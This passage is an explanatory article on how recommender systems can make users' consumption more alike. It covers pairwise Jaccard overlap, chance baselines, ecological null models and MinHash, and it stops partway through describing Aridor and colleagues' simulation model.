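# How recommender systems make users' consumption more alike, measured by pairwise Jaccard overlap

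## Recommenders, consumption sets and the three conditions compared

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a user. The items may be films, songs, news articles, products or other people to follow. Netflix, Amazon, Spotify and YouTube all run such systems, and much of what people consume there comes through recommendations. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) cites reports from 2008 that over 60% of Netflix's rentals and 35% of Amazon's sales came through recommendations.

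A recommender system might direct each user to different items, or it might lead people with quite different tastes to the same few hundred titles, which researchers call homogenisation. One common way to measure homogenisation is to compute the Jaccard index for pairs of users (the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed) and average the results. This average is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the average for what the same people would have consumed without the system.

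### How a recommender chooses items

The simplest method ranks items by popularity and shows everyone the same list. A newspaper's "most read" box and a best-seller chart both work this way. The method needs no data about the individual user.

Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items, such as genre, author or mood, and suggests items that resemble those the user has rated highly. It can suggest a song that nobody has played yet, provided someone has described it. As Hosanagar and colleagues note, it is bad at suggesting items from other genres, because they have too little in common with the items the user rated highly.

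Collaborative filtering ignores item descriptions and works from records of who consumed what. Some versions find users with similar histories and suggest what those users liked. Others, including ItemKNN, find items that tend to appear in the same people's histories as the items a user already has, and suggest those. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is a well-known example. Matrix factorisation, another form of collaborative filtering, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. It scores an item for a user by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Training adjusts the numbers until items that people chose score highly for them, and the scores of items a user has not tried then serve as predictions. Many newer systems replace the multiplication with a neural network, and hybrid systems combine item descriptions with behaviour.

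Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) point out in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that collaborative filters cannot suggest an item with little history, even to someone who would love it, because they rely on past sales or ratings. This directly affects overlap, since items with many buyers are suggested more often and so gain more buyers, and retraining the system on the new sales strengthens the effect. Designers can counter this by giving popular items less weight. The effect on overlap also depends on the method. In the simulations in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), several recommenders made users more similar as they followed more recommendations, while ItemKNN and one neural method made them less similar when they followed a great many.

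### Overlap, diversity and concentration

A user's consumption set is the unordered collection of distinct items they consumed in a given period. Someone who played one album forty times and another once has a consumption set of two albums. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, define the set as ordered, but the order does not affect overlap. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) applies the Jaccard index to the lists that users see rather than to what they consume. People ignore much of what they see, so overlap between these lists does not measure overlap between consumption sets.

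Writers on this subject often use "diversity" for several different things. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, went through 144 articles and found the terminology so fragmented that they built a new scheme, which sorts effects by whether they concern individuals, items, AI models or the whole system. For present purposes three quantities need to stay apart:

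- **Overlap** concerns pairs of users, and how many items their consumption sets share.
- **Within-user diversity** concerns one person, and how varied that person's own consumption is.
- **Concentration** concerns the catalogue, and how unequally total consumption falls across the items. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and close to 1 when a handful of items take nearly everything.

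In an invented example, a music service has eleven albums and three users, each of whom plays three different albums a month, once each. Without recommendations, the users stay within their favourite genres. The service then starts recommending one pop album and one hip-hop album to everybody, and each user plays them in place of two earlier choices.

| User | Choosing alone | With recommendations |
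|---|---|---|
| Ines | jazz 1, jazz 2, jazz 3 | jazz 1, pop, hip-hop |
| Tom | metal 1, metal 2, metal 3 | metal 1, pop, hip-hop |
| Yusuf | folk 1, folk 2, folk 3 | folk 1, pop, hip-hop |

Each user now listens to three genres instead of one, so within-user diversity has risen, but the users have also become more alike. Before, no two users had an album in common. Now any two share two of the four albums they have played between them, which raises their Jaccard index from 0 to 0.5. The Gini coefficient over the eleven albums rises from 0.18 to 0.67. Extra listening cannot explain these changes, because every user plays three albums in both months.

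Other combinations are also possible. If the service had led everyone to play only jazz 1, 2 and 3, overlap would be complete and each person's listening would be as narrow as before. Users can also narrow into separate niches, and *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* gives this case as the reason for measuring overlap separately. If Ines plays jazz 1 a hundred times, plays become more concentrated but no consumption set changes. An analyst can calculate the Gini coefficient from sales totals alone, but needs individual records to calculate overlap.

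The table's combination of broader individual consumption and a narrower crowd also appeared when Fleder and Hosanagar simulated a market with a collaborative filter that gave popular products less weight. Each simulated customer bought more distinct products than before, yet the Gini coefficient still rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74. The filter often introduced different customers to the same new products.

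Later writers named this pattern the "diversity paradox", but recent work casts doubt on the part about individual diversity. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran simulations on shopping and music data, setting the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone. At the end of a run, users with higher adoption rates could look more diverse individually. But when the researchers fixed the rate and followed users over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender they tested. Whether recommendations broaden people's consumption therefore depends on whether users are compared with others who follow fewer recommendations or with themselves at an earlier time.

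### The dispute over fragmentation

The first public worry about personalisation was that it would leave people with too little in common. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described "the Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took this as a warning. Sunstein (2001) argued in *Democracy and the Internet* that people in a democracy should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, and that most citizens should have a range of common experiences. Without common experiences, he thought, a mixed society would find it harder to solve its problems, and its members might even struggle to understand one another.

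Most of Sunstein's examples in 2001 were services where users set their own filters. Six years later, he wrote about recommenders in *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, saying that other people can now use collaborative filtering to build a Daily Me for you. He pointed to studies that sorted many Amazon customers into "red-state" and "blue-state" camps, each of which received matching suggestions.

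The activist Eli Pariser went further, arguing that viewers of a cable channel about golf at least share it with other golfers, whereas each person is alone in what he called a filter bubble. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, he described it as "a centrifugal force, pulling us apart". Hosanagar and colleagues report a more everyday concern from Pattie Maes, who created one of the first recommenders. She said that people go to a film partly because everyone else is talking about it and they want to join in.

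Greg Linden, who helped to build Amazon's original recommender, said that personalisation exists to help people discover things. Chris Anderson, who wrote *The Long Tail* (2006), thought recommenders would move people from hits to niches. But recommenders can also make consumption more alike, because they pass information between strangers. If a customer buys an album because the system suggested it from another customer's purchases, the two now share an item they might not have shared otherwise. Collaborative filtering does this routinely, and its tendency to favour items with a long sales record strengthens the effect. In a 2005 model by the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, easier search and communication could produce either a "global village" or "cyber-Balkans", depending on how strongly people prefer to specialise.

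Much of this argument conflated within-user diversity with overlap between users. Sunstein's demand for unchosen encounters is mainly about the first, and his demand for common experiences is about the second. The service in the table would satisfy both demands. Hosanagar and colleagues made the dispute testable by defining fragmentation and homogenisation purely as changes in the overlap of items consumed, setting aside whether people's underlying tastes converge. In their data, from a single music service, overlap increased.

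That definition fits Maes's worry well, since people talk about particular films. It fits Sunstein's less well, because two people who read opposing articles about the same election share a subject but no item. Average overlap can also rise while two political camps drift apart, if members of each camp become similar enough to one another, so Hosanagar and colleagues asked separately whether some users moved closer together while others moved farther apart.

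### Recommendation, no recommendation and the oracle

A claim that a recommender makes people more alike needs a baseline for comparison. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) compare three conditions in a simulated market. With no recommendation, users choose based on their own beliefs and what they have learned by consuming similar items. With recommendation, they also get suggestions from a system with useful but incomplete information about what they will enjoy. The third condition is an oracle, a hypothetical recommender that has exact information about how much each user would value every item and always suggests the best one that user has not yet tried.

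Comparing consumption with and without recommendations shows the system's effect. This is a stricter test than counting sales that came through a recommendation, as the Netflix and Amazon figures do. Aridor and colleagues give the example of someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick*. A recommender will very likely suggest the sequel, but the viewer may well have watched it anyway, in which case the suggestion does not change the consumption set.

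"No recommendation" can mean several things, and the result may depend on which one a researcher picks. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the Gini coefficient was 0.72 when customers had no outside suggestions, 0.81 with a basic collaborative filter and 0.85 with a list of the five best sellers. The filter therefore appears to concentrate sales when compared with no suggestions, but to spread them out when compared with the best-seller list. These figures measure concentration, but the same problem arises with overlap. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a further problem with experiments on live services, which is that users who receive no recommendations are still influenced by the choices of users who do.

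Nearly everyone likes some of the same items, so well-informed users would share part of their consumption with or without a recommender. Overlap under the oracle measures this shared taste, and any overlap under recommendation beyond that level is excess homogenisation. Aridor and colleagues found that overlap was highest with recommendation, lower under the oracle and lowest without recommendation. Their unaided users were less alike than their true tastes warranted because they did not know which items were widely liked and kept exploring near whatever they had happened to try.

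When the results fall in that order, the effect of the system splits into two parts. Suppose the average Jaccard index is 0.02 without recommendations, 0.05 under the oracle and 0.09 with recommendations (invented figures again). The system has raised overlap by 0.07. Perfectly informed users would have shown 0.03 of that increase, and the remaining 0.04 is excess. A researcher who compared only the conditions with and without recommendations would report the whole 0.07 and could not tell how much of it was excess.

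The subtraction compares levels of overlap without accounting for which items people share, so a system could match the oracle's 0.05 by getting everyone to consume the same mediocre hits. The oracle also scores each item by its value to one user, which leaves out whatever people gain from having seen the same film as their friends. Finally, an oracle can be built only when a researcher has specified everyone's tastes in advance, which in practice means in a simulation. Studies of real listeners and shoppers can therefore estimate how a recommender affects overlap but cannot directly measure how much of that overlap is excess.

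## The Jaccard index and what moves its average over pairs of users

If one user has consumed *a* items, another has consumed *b*, and *s* of those items are the same, the Jaccard index of their consumption sets is

*J* = *s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*)

Adding *a* and *b* counts each shared item twice, so the formula subtracts *s* once. The index is 0 when two users share no items and 1 when their sets are identical.

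Suppose Ana has seen films 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben has seen films 3, 4 and 5, and Chloe has seen films 4 and 6. Ana and Ben share two of the five films that either has seen, so their Jaccard index is 0.4. Ana and Chloe share one film out of five (0.2), and Ben and Chloe share one out of four (0.25). The mean pairwise Jaccard for the group is the average of these three numbers, about 0.28.

A group of *n* users contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 users form 4,950. Aridor et al. and Barlacchi et al. both average the Jaccard index over every pair.

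The Jaccard index is undefined for two users who have both consumed nothing, because the formula gives 0/0. An analyst can exclude such users, but then a recommender that gets inactive people to start consuming will change who is in the average. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, instead assign such a pair the value expected by chance.

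### How much overlap chance produces

Two users who choose items at random will usually have at least one in common. In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, each user consumes 20 items from a catalogue of 200. If both users in a pair picked at random, each of the second user's items would have a 20/200 chance of being among the first user's, so the pair would share 20 × 20/200 = 2 items on average. Sharing 2 of 38 distinct items gives an index of 2/38, or about 0.053.

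*Using null models to disentangle variation in community dissimilarity* (Chase, Kraft and colleagues, 2011) gives the general rule for ecologists, who use the same index to compare the species at two sites. With *N* items to choose from, the expected overlap is *ab*/*N*, and substituting this for *s* gives the chance level of the index. The result is a close approximation when set sizes are fixed (the exact average in the example is nearer 0.054). Chung and colleagues proved that it is exact when each user instead consumes each item independently with a fixed probability, here 0.1, so that set sizes vary around 20.

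If everyone consumes 40 items instead of 20, random users will share 40 × 40/200 = 8 items on average, and the index rises to 8/72, or 0.11. The chance level has roughly doubled although nobody's tastes have changed. With 100 items each it reaches 0.33, and with 200 it is 1, because everyone has consumed the whole catalogue.

A good recommender may well get people to consume more, which can raise overlap simply because the sets are larger. This part of the rise is called the volume effect. Researchers with real records have to remove it, for example by comparing equal amounts of consumption, before they can say that a system steered people towards the same items. Aridor and colleagues avoid it by having users consume exactly 20 items in all three conditions.

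Unequal set sizes lower the Jaccard index, which cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If one user has consumed 10 items and another 100, the index is at most 10/100 = 0.1, even if the heavy user has consumed everything the light user has. Two users with 20 items each who share only four score higher (4/36 ≈ 0.11). Extra consumption can therefore lower the index. If the heavy user goes from 50 items to 100 while the light user stays at 10, the maximum drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

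The index can rise without users having more items in common. Two users with four items each, two of them in common, have an index of 2/6. If each drops the two items the other lacks, the index rises to 1, though they still have only two items in common.

### Item popularity and the total amount of overlap

The overlaps of all pairs add up to a total that depends only on how many people consumed each item. If *p* users have consumed an item, every pair among those *p* users shares it, and there are *p*(*p* − 1)/2 such pairs. Adding up over the items gives

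sum of *s* over all pairs of users = sum of *p*(*p* − 1)/2 over all items

In the film example, two people have seen film 3, which makes one pair, and three people have seen film 4, which makes three pairs. The other films have one viewer each and add nothing. The total is four, the same as adding up the films each pair shares (2 + 1 + 1).

This total depends on how many people consume each item, not on who they are. An item's contribution grows roughly with the square of its number of consumers, so the total is higher when consumption is concentrated on a few items. Ten items with 10 consumers each contribute 450 shared pairs, while one item with 100 consumers contributes 4,950 for the same amount of consumption. If a recommender moves people from niche items to hits while their set sizes stay the same, average overlap has to rise.

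The identity also sets a minimum for the average overlap. Suppose 100 users each consume 20 items from a catalog of 200. Overlap is lowest when all items are equally popular, with 10 consumers each. Each item is then shared by 45 pairs of users, which gives 200 × 45 = 9,000 shared items across 4,950 pairs, or about 1.8 per pair. The mean Jaccard index therefore cannot go below about 0.048. If users choose at random, pairs share 2 items on average and the mean is about 0.053. So however different people's tastes are, the average over all pairs can fall only slightly below its value under random choice, even though many individual pairs may share nothing.

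The mean Jaccard index depends on how the overlaps are distributed across pairs of users, as well as on item popularity. In both columns below, every item has exactly two consumers and the overlaps add up to four.

| | Two camps | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| User 2 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| User 3 | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| User 4 | {3, 4} | {4, 1} |
| Pairs that share something | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
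| Mean pairwise Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The difference arises because the index grows faster than the number of shared items. Two users with two items each have an index of 1/3 if they share one item and 1 if they share both. The same total overlap therefore gives a higher average when it is concentrated in a few pairs.

Average overlap can therefore rise while people split into camps. Moving the four users from the ring to the two camps raises the mean, although more pairs then have nothing in common. The same happens on a larger scale if the 100 users split into ten camps of ten, and everyone in a camp consumes the same 20 items, which nobody outside it consumes. The mean Jaccard index is then 0.091, well above the 0.053 for people choosing at random.

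Arrangement is one reason overlap and concentration need not move together. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated several recommenders. They found that content filtering and matrix factorisation homogenised users to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items.

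Some ecologists use a measure that ignores arrangement. In *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization*, Blowes, McGill and colleagues (2024) divide the number of species in a whole region by the average number at a site. For users, this means dividing the number of distinct items that anyone consumed by the average set size. This ratio is 2 for both the ring and the camps. It always equals one divided by the average occupancy, which is the share of sites where a typical species lives, or the share of users who consume a typical item. So on this measure sites become more alike exactly when average occupancy rises. Blowes and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: the number of widespread species can grow, widespread species can replace rare ones, or rare ones can die out. In their 525 data sets, the most common result was no change. The average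 trend was weakly towards homogenisation, mainly because the number of widespread species, which correspond to hit items, grew.

An average over pairs also cannot show whether larger groups have anything in common. *Multiple site dissimilarity quantifies compositional heterogeneity among several sites* (Baselga, 2013) makes this objection to averaging dissimilarities between pairs of sites. Three users with the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} have a mean Jaccard index of 1/3, and so do three users with {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1}. Everyone in the first group has consumed item 1, but no item is common to everyone in the second. If the concern is Sunstein's, that most citizens should have some experiences in common, the first group is better off.

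*Rarity facets of biodiversity* explains zeta diversity, a series of averages that captures this difference. The first is the average number of species at one site, the second is the average number shared by two sites, the third by three sites, and so on. The series is 2, 1, 1 for the first group of users and 2, 1, 0 for the second. Including species shared by more than two sites can also change a conclusion about real communities. *Millennia of Metacommunity Diversification and Homogenization Captured by Sedimentary Ancient DNA* reports that homogenisation over time was significant for subsets of up to five communities but not for all the communities together.

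### Dice, overlap and cosine

Several other indices use the same three numbers, *a*, *b* and *s*. The Dice index, which ecologists call Sørensen's, divides the overlap by the average set size. The overlap coefficient divides it by the size of the smaller set, and cosine similarity divides it by the square root of *ab*.

| Index | Formula | 20 and 20 items, 2 shared | 40 and 40 items, 8 shared | 10 and 100 items, 10 shared |
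|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | *s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Dice | 2*s* / (*a* + *b*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Overlap coefficient | *s* / smaller of *a* and *b* | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | *s* / √(*ab*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The first two columns of numbers show the chance levels for a catalogue of 200. Every index roughly doubles between them, so switching to another index does not remove the volume effect.

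The overlap coefficient removes the ceiling that unequal set sizes impose. *Spatial distribution, movements, and geographic range of Steller sea lions* uses it for that reason to compare lists of the animals seen at pairs of sites, which ranged from 1 animal to 286. Its drawback is that a very large set contains much of any small set by chance. If a heavy user has consumed half the catalogue, a light user who picks at random will score about 0.5 with them.

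Dice equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, but the averages can behave differently. When all sets are the same size, Dice, cosine and the overlap coefficient all equal the number of shared items divided by that size, so their averages over all pairs depend only on item popularity. The camps and the ring both have a mean Dice index of 0.33. With sets of equal size, Dice is therefore better than Jaccard for testing whether a recommender increased the total amount of sharing. Reporting both indices can show whether a change in mean Jaccard comes from how the sharing is arranged among pairs.

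Cosine similarity also works on counts, such as how often each user played each song. Two people who play the same ten songs have a Jaccard index of 1, but the cosine similarity of their play counts is below 1 if they have different favourites. *A Reverse Taxonomic Approach to Assess Macrofaunal Distribution Patterns* applies cosine similarity to the abundance of each species.

### Which pairs, which items and which period

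The average can be taken over all pairs or only some, and the choice can reverse a simulated result. Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the one whose preferences look most similar in the recommender's model, then repeat the analysis with random pairs. Random pairs estimate the average over all pairs, while nearest-neighbour pairs show whether users with similar tastes are converging. In the two camps, every user's nearest neighbour has an identical set, so the nearest-neighbour average is 1, compared with 0.33 in the ring.

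Nearest-neighbour averages tend to rise as more users join, because each user then has more candidates for a close match. When the recommender's model determines which users count as similar, two recommenders may produce different pairs from the same population. A system that ranks items only by popularity represents every user identically, so it offers no basis for choosing a neighbour.

The index also depends on what counts as an item. Two listeners who play different songs by the same singer have an index of 0 if the items are songs and 1 if they are artists. Barlacchi and colleagues found much more overlap among Amazon shoppers than among users of Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to, and attributed this to the larger and more fragmented range of items on Last.fm. Their Amazon data contained 1,448 items after filtering, which seem to be product categories, since the examples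 include "coffee". The Last.fm data contained 9,254 artists. Two random sets of 20 items have an average index of about 0.007 when drawn from 1,448 items and 0.001 when drawn from 9,254. Raw levels from the two services are therefore not comparable, though one can still compare how each changes as users follow more recommendations.

The index also depends on the period over which consumption is counted. A cumulative set contains everything a user has consumed since the start, while a per-period set contains only what they consumed in, say, the past month. Cumulative sets keep growing, which raises the index expected by chance if the catalogue stays the same size. They also respond slowly to changes in consumption. If two users with 100 unshared items each spend a month consuming the same 10 new ones, their index for that month is 1, but their cumulative index is only 10/210, or 0.048. With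 monthly sets, a film that one user sees in January and the other in March does not count as shared.

Chaney and colleagues use cumulative sets, but each of their users consumes exactly one item per step, so all users' sets are the same size at any given moment. They then subtract the index the same pairs would have had with ideal recommendations, their version of the oracle. Growth in the sets affects both sides of that subtraction, so it distorts the result much less than it would distort a simple comparison of early and late periods.

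Because the Jaccard index ignores repeats, it can miss a real change in behaviour. In the Last.fm simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the most popular items gained plays but almost no new listeners, since most of the extra plays came from people who already listened to them. *p* in the popularity identity also has to be the number of distinct users of an item, because using total plays would count each repeat play as another user.

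### Null models from ecology

Ecologists have dealt with these problems for decades, since sites differ in how many species they hold just as users differ in how many items they consume. They usually use a null model, which generates random data that keeps some features of the real data fixed. Comparing the real data with the random data shows how much of the observed similarity those features can account for.

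The simplest correction subtracts the chance level from the index, and Chung and colleagues call the result the centred coefficient. In the same catalogue of 200 items, a pair with 40 items each and an index of 0.12 is only 0.009 above chance, while a pair with 20 items each has a lower index, 0.10, but is 0.047 above chance. To test whether a single pair is further from chance than random variation would explain, Chung and colleagues repeatedly resample the two records separately, which breaks any link between them, and recalculate the coefficient each time.

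The simple chance level assumes that a user is equally likely to consume any item, which is unrealistic for a catalogue with hits. Suppose the 200 items include 20 hits, and each user picks 10 hits and 10 other items at random. Two users will share 5 hits and about 0.6 other items on average, giving an index of about 0.16. That is three times the simple chance level, although neither user influences the other and they share no special taste.

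A method that Chase and colleagues adapted from the palaeontologists David Raup and Rex Crick takes popularity into account. Applied to users, it works as follows:

1. Count the items that each of two users has consumed and the number they share.
2. List every item that anyone in the data has consumed, with the proportion of users who consumed it.
3. Draw two random sets of the same sizes from this list, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its popularity, and count how many items they share. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
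4. Work out how often the random sets share more items than the real users do, counting each tie as half.
5. Subtract 0.5 from that proportion and double the result.

The score is −1 if the real users share more than any of the random sets, 0 if their overlap is typical, and 1 if they share less than all the random sets. It accounts for set size, so it suits groups of users who consume different amounts.

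The third step is the weak point for research on recommenders. A system that sends everyone to the same hits changes the popularity of items. If the analyst takes popularity from data that the system has already influenced, the random sets will also share more items, and the comparison will remove part of the effect being measured. One way to avoid this is to use the popularities from the condition without recommendations for both groups.

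Stricter null models preserve every user's set size and every item's popularity exactly. The Curveball algorithm does this through repeated trades. In each trade, it takes two users, pools the items that only one of them has, and redistributes these at random, keeping each user's total the same. *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks* (Carstens, Berger and Strona, 2018) explains that after many trades between random pairs, every arrangement with the right totals is equally likely. *Ecological network analysis reveals cancer-dependent chaperone-client interaction structure and robustness*, a study of protein networks, compared Jaccard indices with those from 1,000 such shuffles. It warns that the method is conservative and can miss real effects.

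The shuffles preserve every item's popularity so, by the identity, they also preserve the total overlap over all pairs. They can change the mean Jaccard only by changing how that overlap is distributed among the pairs, as it differs between the ring and the camps. *Environmental Gradients Shape Mammal and Galliform Bird Communities in a Mountain Reserve* compared the mean Jaccard dissimilarity of its sites with 9,999 shuffles of this kind. The same test on users could show whether they cluster into taste groups, but not whether a recommender had increased the total overlap.

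The results of any null model that draws from a pool also depend on what the pool contains. Chase and colleagues warn that an overly large pool makes all communities look exceptionally alike. If a music service drew random sets from its worldwide catalogue, listeners in one country would look remarkably similar, mostly because they speak the same language. A pool of only the items consumed in that country would be better for studying the recommender.

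### Why pairs are not independent observations

One hundred users form 4,950 pairs, and each user appears in 99 of them. If one user starts listening to nothing but chart hits, 99 values may change at once. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will therefore usually be too small. In the extreme case, where a pair's index is just the sum of the two users' general tendencies to overlap with others, the true standard error is about ten times the naive one.

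A permutation test deals with this by shuffling whole users. To compare people with and without recommendations, the analyst calculates the mean Jaccard within each group and takes the difference. They then randomly reassign the users to two groups of the same sizes, keeping each person's consumption set intact, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of random differences at least as large as the real one. If the same users appear before and after a change, the analyst can instead randomly choose, for each person, whether to swap the before and after sets.

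Fraser, Villaseñor and colleagues used this approach in *Late quaternary biotic homogenization of North American mammalian faunas* (2022) on 366 sites, most of them fossil or archaeological, spanning 30,000 years. They shuffled whole sites among seven periods and compared the actual averages with those from the shuffles. Mean Jaccard similarity stayed within the range of the shuffles for most of that time, then more than doubled, rising by 0.15, between the period that began 10,000 years ago and the present. Drawing the same number of sites from each period did not change the pattern. This kind of shuffle can show that a difference is larger than a random division would produce, but not what caused it. If one group of users consumes more, the volume effect can still explain the whole difference.

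To get a confidence interval, the analyst can resample users with replacement and recalculate the mean each time. Some users will appear more than once in a sample, and the analyst should leave out pairs that match a user with their own copy, because these always have an index of 1. With 100 users, they make up about 1% of pairs, which is enough to raise a mean of 0.05 to about 0.06.

Simulations offer an easier way, since a researcher can run the whole population again. The runs are independent of each other, even though the pairs of users within a run are not. Aridor and colleagues simulated 100 populations for each combination of settings, Chaney and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and Barlacchi and colleagues repeated each configuration five times.

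### Estimating the index for millions of users

A service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs, too many to regularly compare one by one. A random sample of pairs is often enough to estimate the overall average. Another option is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages.

The method puts all the items in a random order and records which of each user's items comes first. The probability that two users have the same first item equals their Jaccard index. Of the items that at least one of them has consumed, each is equally likely to come first, and the users' first items match when, and only when, they have both consumed that item. In practice, a hash function supplies the order by turning each item's name into an effectively random number. The process is repeated with, say, 200 different hash functions, and the fraction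 that give a match estimates the index.

The estimate for a single pair is rough when overlap is low. If the true index is 0.05, 200 orderings give a standard error of about 0.015. The average over all pairs is easier to estimate and does not require comparing any pair directly. For each ordering, the analyst groups users by their first item. A group of *c* users contains *c*(*c* − 1)/2 matching pairs, the same expression as in the popularity identity. The total across groups, divided by the number of all pairs, estimates the mean Jaccard index. Each ordering takes one pass through the consumption records, and the spread of the results across orderings shows how much error the method adds.

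## Theory: recommendation, no recommendation and an oracle in one model

The three-way comparison in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (ACM Conference on Recommender Systems, 2020) was motivated by a finding that real film viewers' choices became more alike over time even when they ignored recommendations. Aridor and colleagues built a model that reproduces this trend and used it to work out how recommendations affect the overlap between users.

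### Narrowing among MovieLens users

In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) studied MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations for other films. They asked whether the films a person rates become more similar over time, and whether recommendations are the cause.

GroupLens (2014), the research group that runs MovieLens, summarizes the method. The researchers removed each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens suggests those films to learn about new members. They also removed the next three months of ratings, since people might still have been rating films they saw before joining. They divided the rest of each user's history into blocks of ten consecutive ratings. They measured how similar the films were using the tag genome, a data set that describes each film's content with many tags.

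GroupLens compared followers, who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with ignorers, who never took any. In both groups, users' films became slightly more alike between the start and end of their histories. The narrowing was smaller among followers, who also gave the films higher ratings. GroupLens concluded that narrowing happens naturally as people develop preferences, and that recommendations can slow it.

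The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because users sorted themselves into the groups. People who take suggestions may be more curious about unfamiliar films. Nguyen's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies*, adds that followers were also shown more varied recommendations. This fits either explanation, since someone who rates varied films will probably get varied suggestions. A later field experiment on MovieLens avoided the problem by assigning users to groups at random.

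The 2014 results concern the diversity of each user's own consumption. They don't show whether followers became more like each other, which is the subject of the model's new prediction.

### Values and beliefs in the model

The model's central assumption is that people do not know how much they will enjoy an item until they have tried it. Each user starts with beliefs about every item, picks the one that looks best, learns its actual value and updates those beliefs. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar had presented a simpler version in *The Ex-Ante View of Recommender System Design* (2019), where they argued that designers should try to predict what people will choose as well as what they will like.

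The true value of an item to a user is

value = personal part + β × common part

The common part is how good the item is in general, which is the same for everyone. The personal part is how far this user's taste departs from that. If β is 0, other people's opinions are useless as a guide. If β is large, everyone ranks the items almost the same way.

The items sit on a circle, and the distance *d* between two of them is the number of steps along the shorter way round. Nearby items are similar, so their values tend to be similar. The correlation between two items' values is ρ^*d*, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent items, 0.25 for items two steps apart, and about 0.001 for items ten steps apart. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation at ten steps is 0.35.

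Users know that values are related in this way, so they learn about other items when they try one. In an example from Aridor and colleagues, someone who enjoys *The Matrix* will expect more from the sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded*, but will hardly change their mind about *La La Land*. All the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, which makes the updating simple. If the first item a user tries turns out better than expected by some amount, the expected value of an item at distance *d* rises by ρ^*d* times that amount. The user also becomes less uncertain about that other item, and its variance falls to 1 − ρ^(2*d*) of what it was.

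People may dislike uncertainty, and the parameter γ measures how much. A user gives each untried item the score

score = expected value − (γ/2) × variance

and consumes the item with the highest score. A user with γ = 0 is risk-neutral and considers only the expected value. A user with a high γ will accept a lower expected value in return for knowing what to expect.

### An example with four items

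The paper illustrates narrowing with a circle of four items. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. Every item starts with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. The user tries item 0 first, and it turns out to be worth either 0.5 or −0.5.

| | Items 1 and 3 (next door) | Item 2 (opposite) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if item 0 was worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
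| Expected value if item 0 was worth −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Variance in either case | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

After a good experience with item 0, its neighbours have a higher expected value and a lower variance than more distant items, so every user stays close to item 0, regardless of how risk-averse they are.

After a bad experience, a risk-neutral user goes to the opposite side of the circle, where the expected value is higher. For a risk-averse user, the scores are −0.25 − 0.375γ for a neighbour and −0.125 − 0.46875γ for the opposite item. These are equal at γ = 4/3, and above that the user picks a neighbour of the item they just disliked, because its value is less uncertain.

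Users can therefore narrow their consumption with no recommender involved. They learn about nearby items from each choice, which makes them more likely to choose another nearby item. A user who starts in a fairly good area may never find a better one.

### What users learn in each condition

Without recommendation, users start with guesses about their personal tastes that are independent of other users' guesses. They have no information about which items are generally good, so they initially expect the common part of every item to be 0.

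With recommendation, users also learn the common part of every item exactly. The system does not know their personal tastes or initial beliefs. It might, for instance, show the average rating others gave each item. Users combine this information with their own beliefs, so they may well not choose the item with the highest common part. The results are the same whether the system or the user combines the information.

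The oracle uses both parts of each item's true value to each user, so users in this condition end up with the 20 items worth most to them.

### The simulations

The equations are too complicated to solve for a whole sequence of choices, so Aridor and colleagues simulated the model. Each population had 100 users, who each chose 20 different items from a catalogue of 200. The researchers varied four settings:

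| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion, γ | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 5 |
| Standard deviation of values, σ | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| Correlation between neighbours, ρ | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Weight of the common part, β | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 2, 5 |

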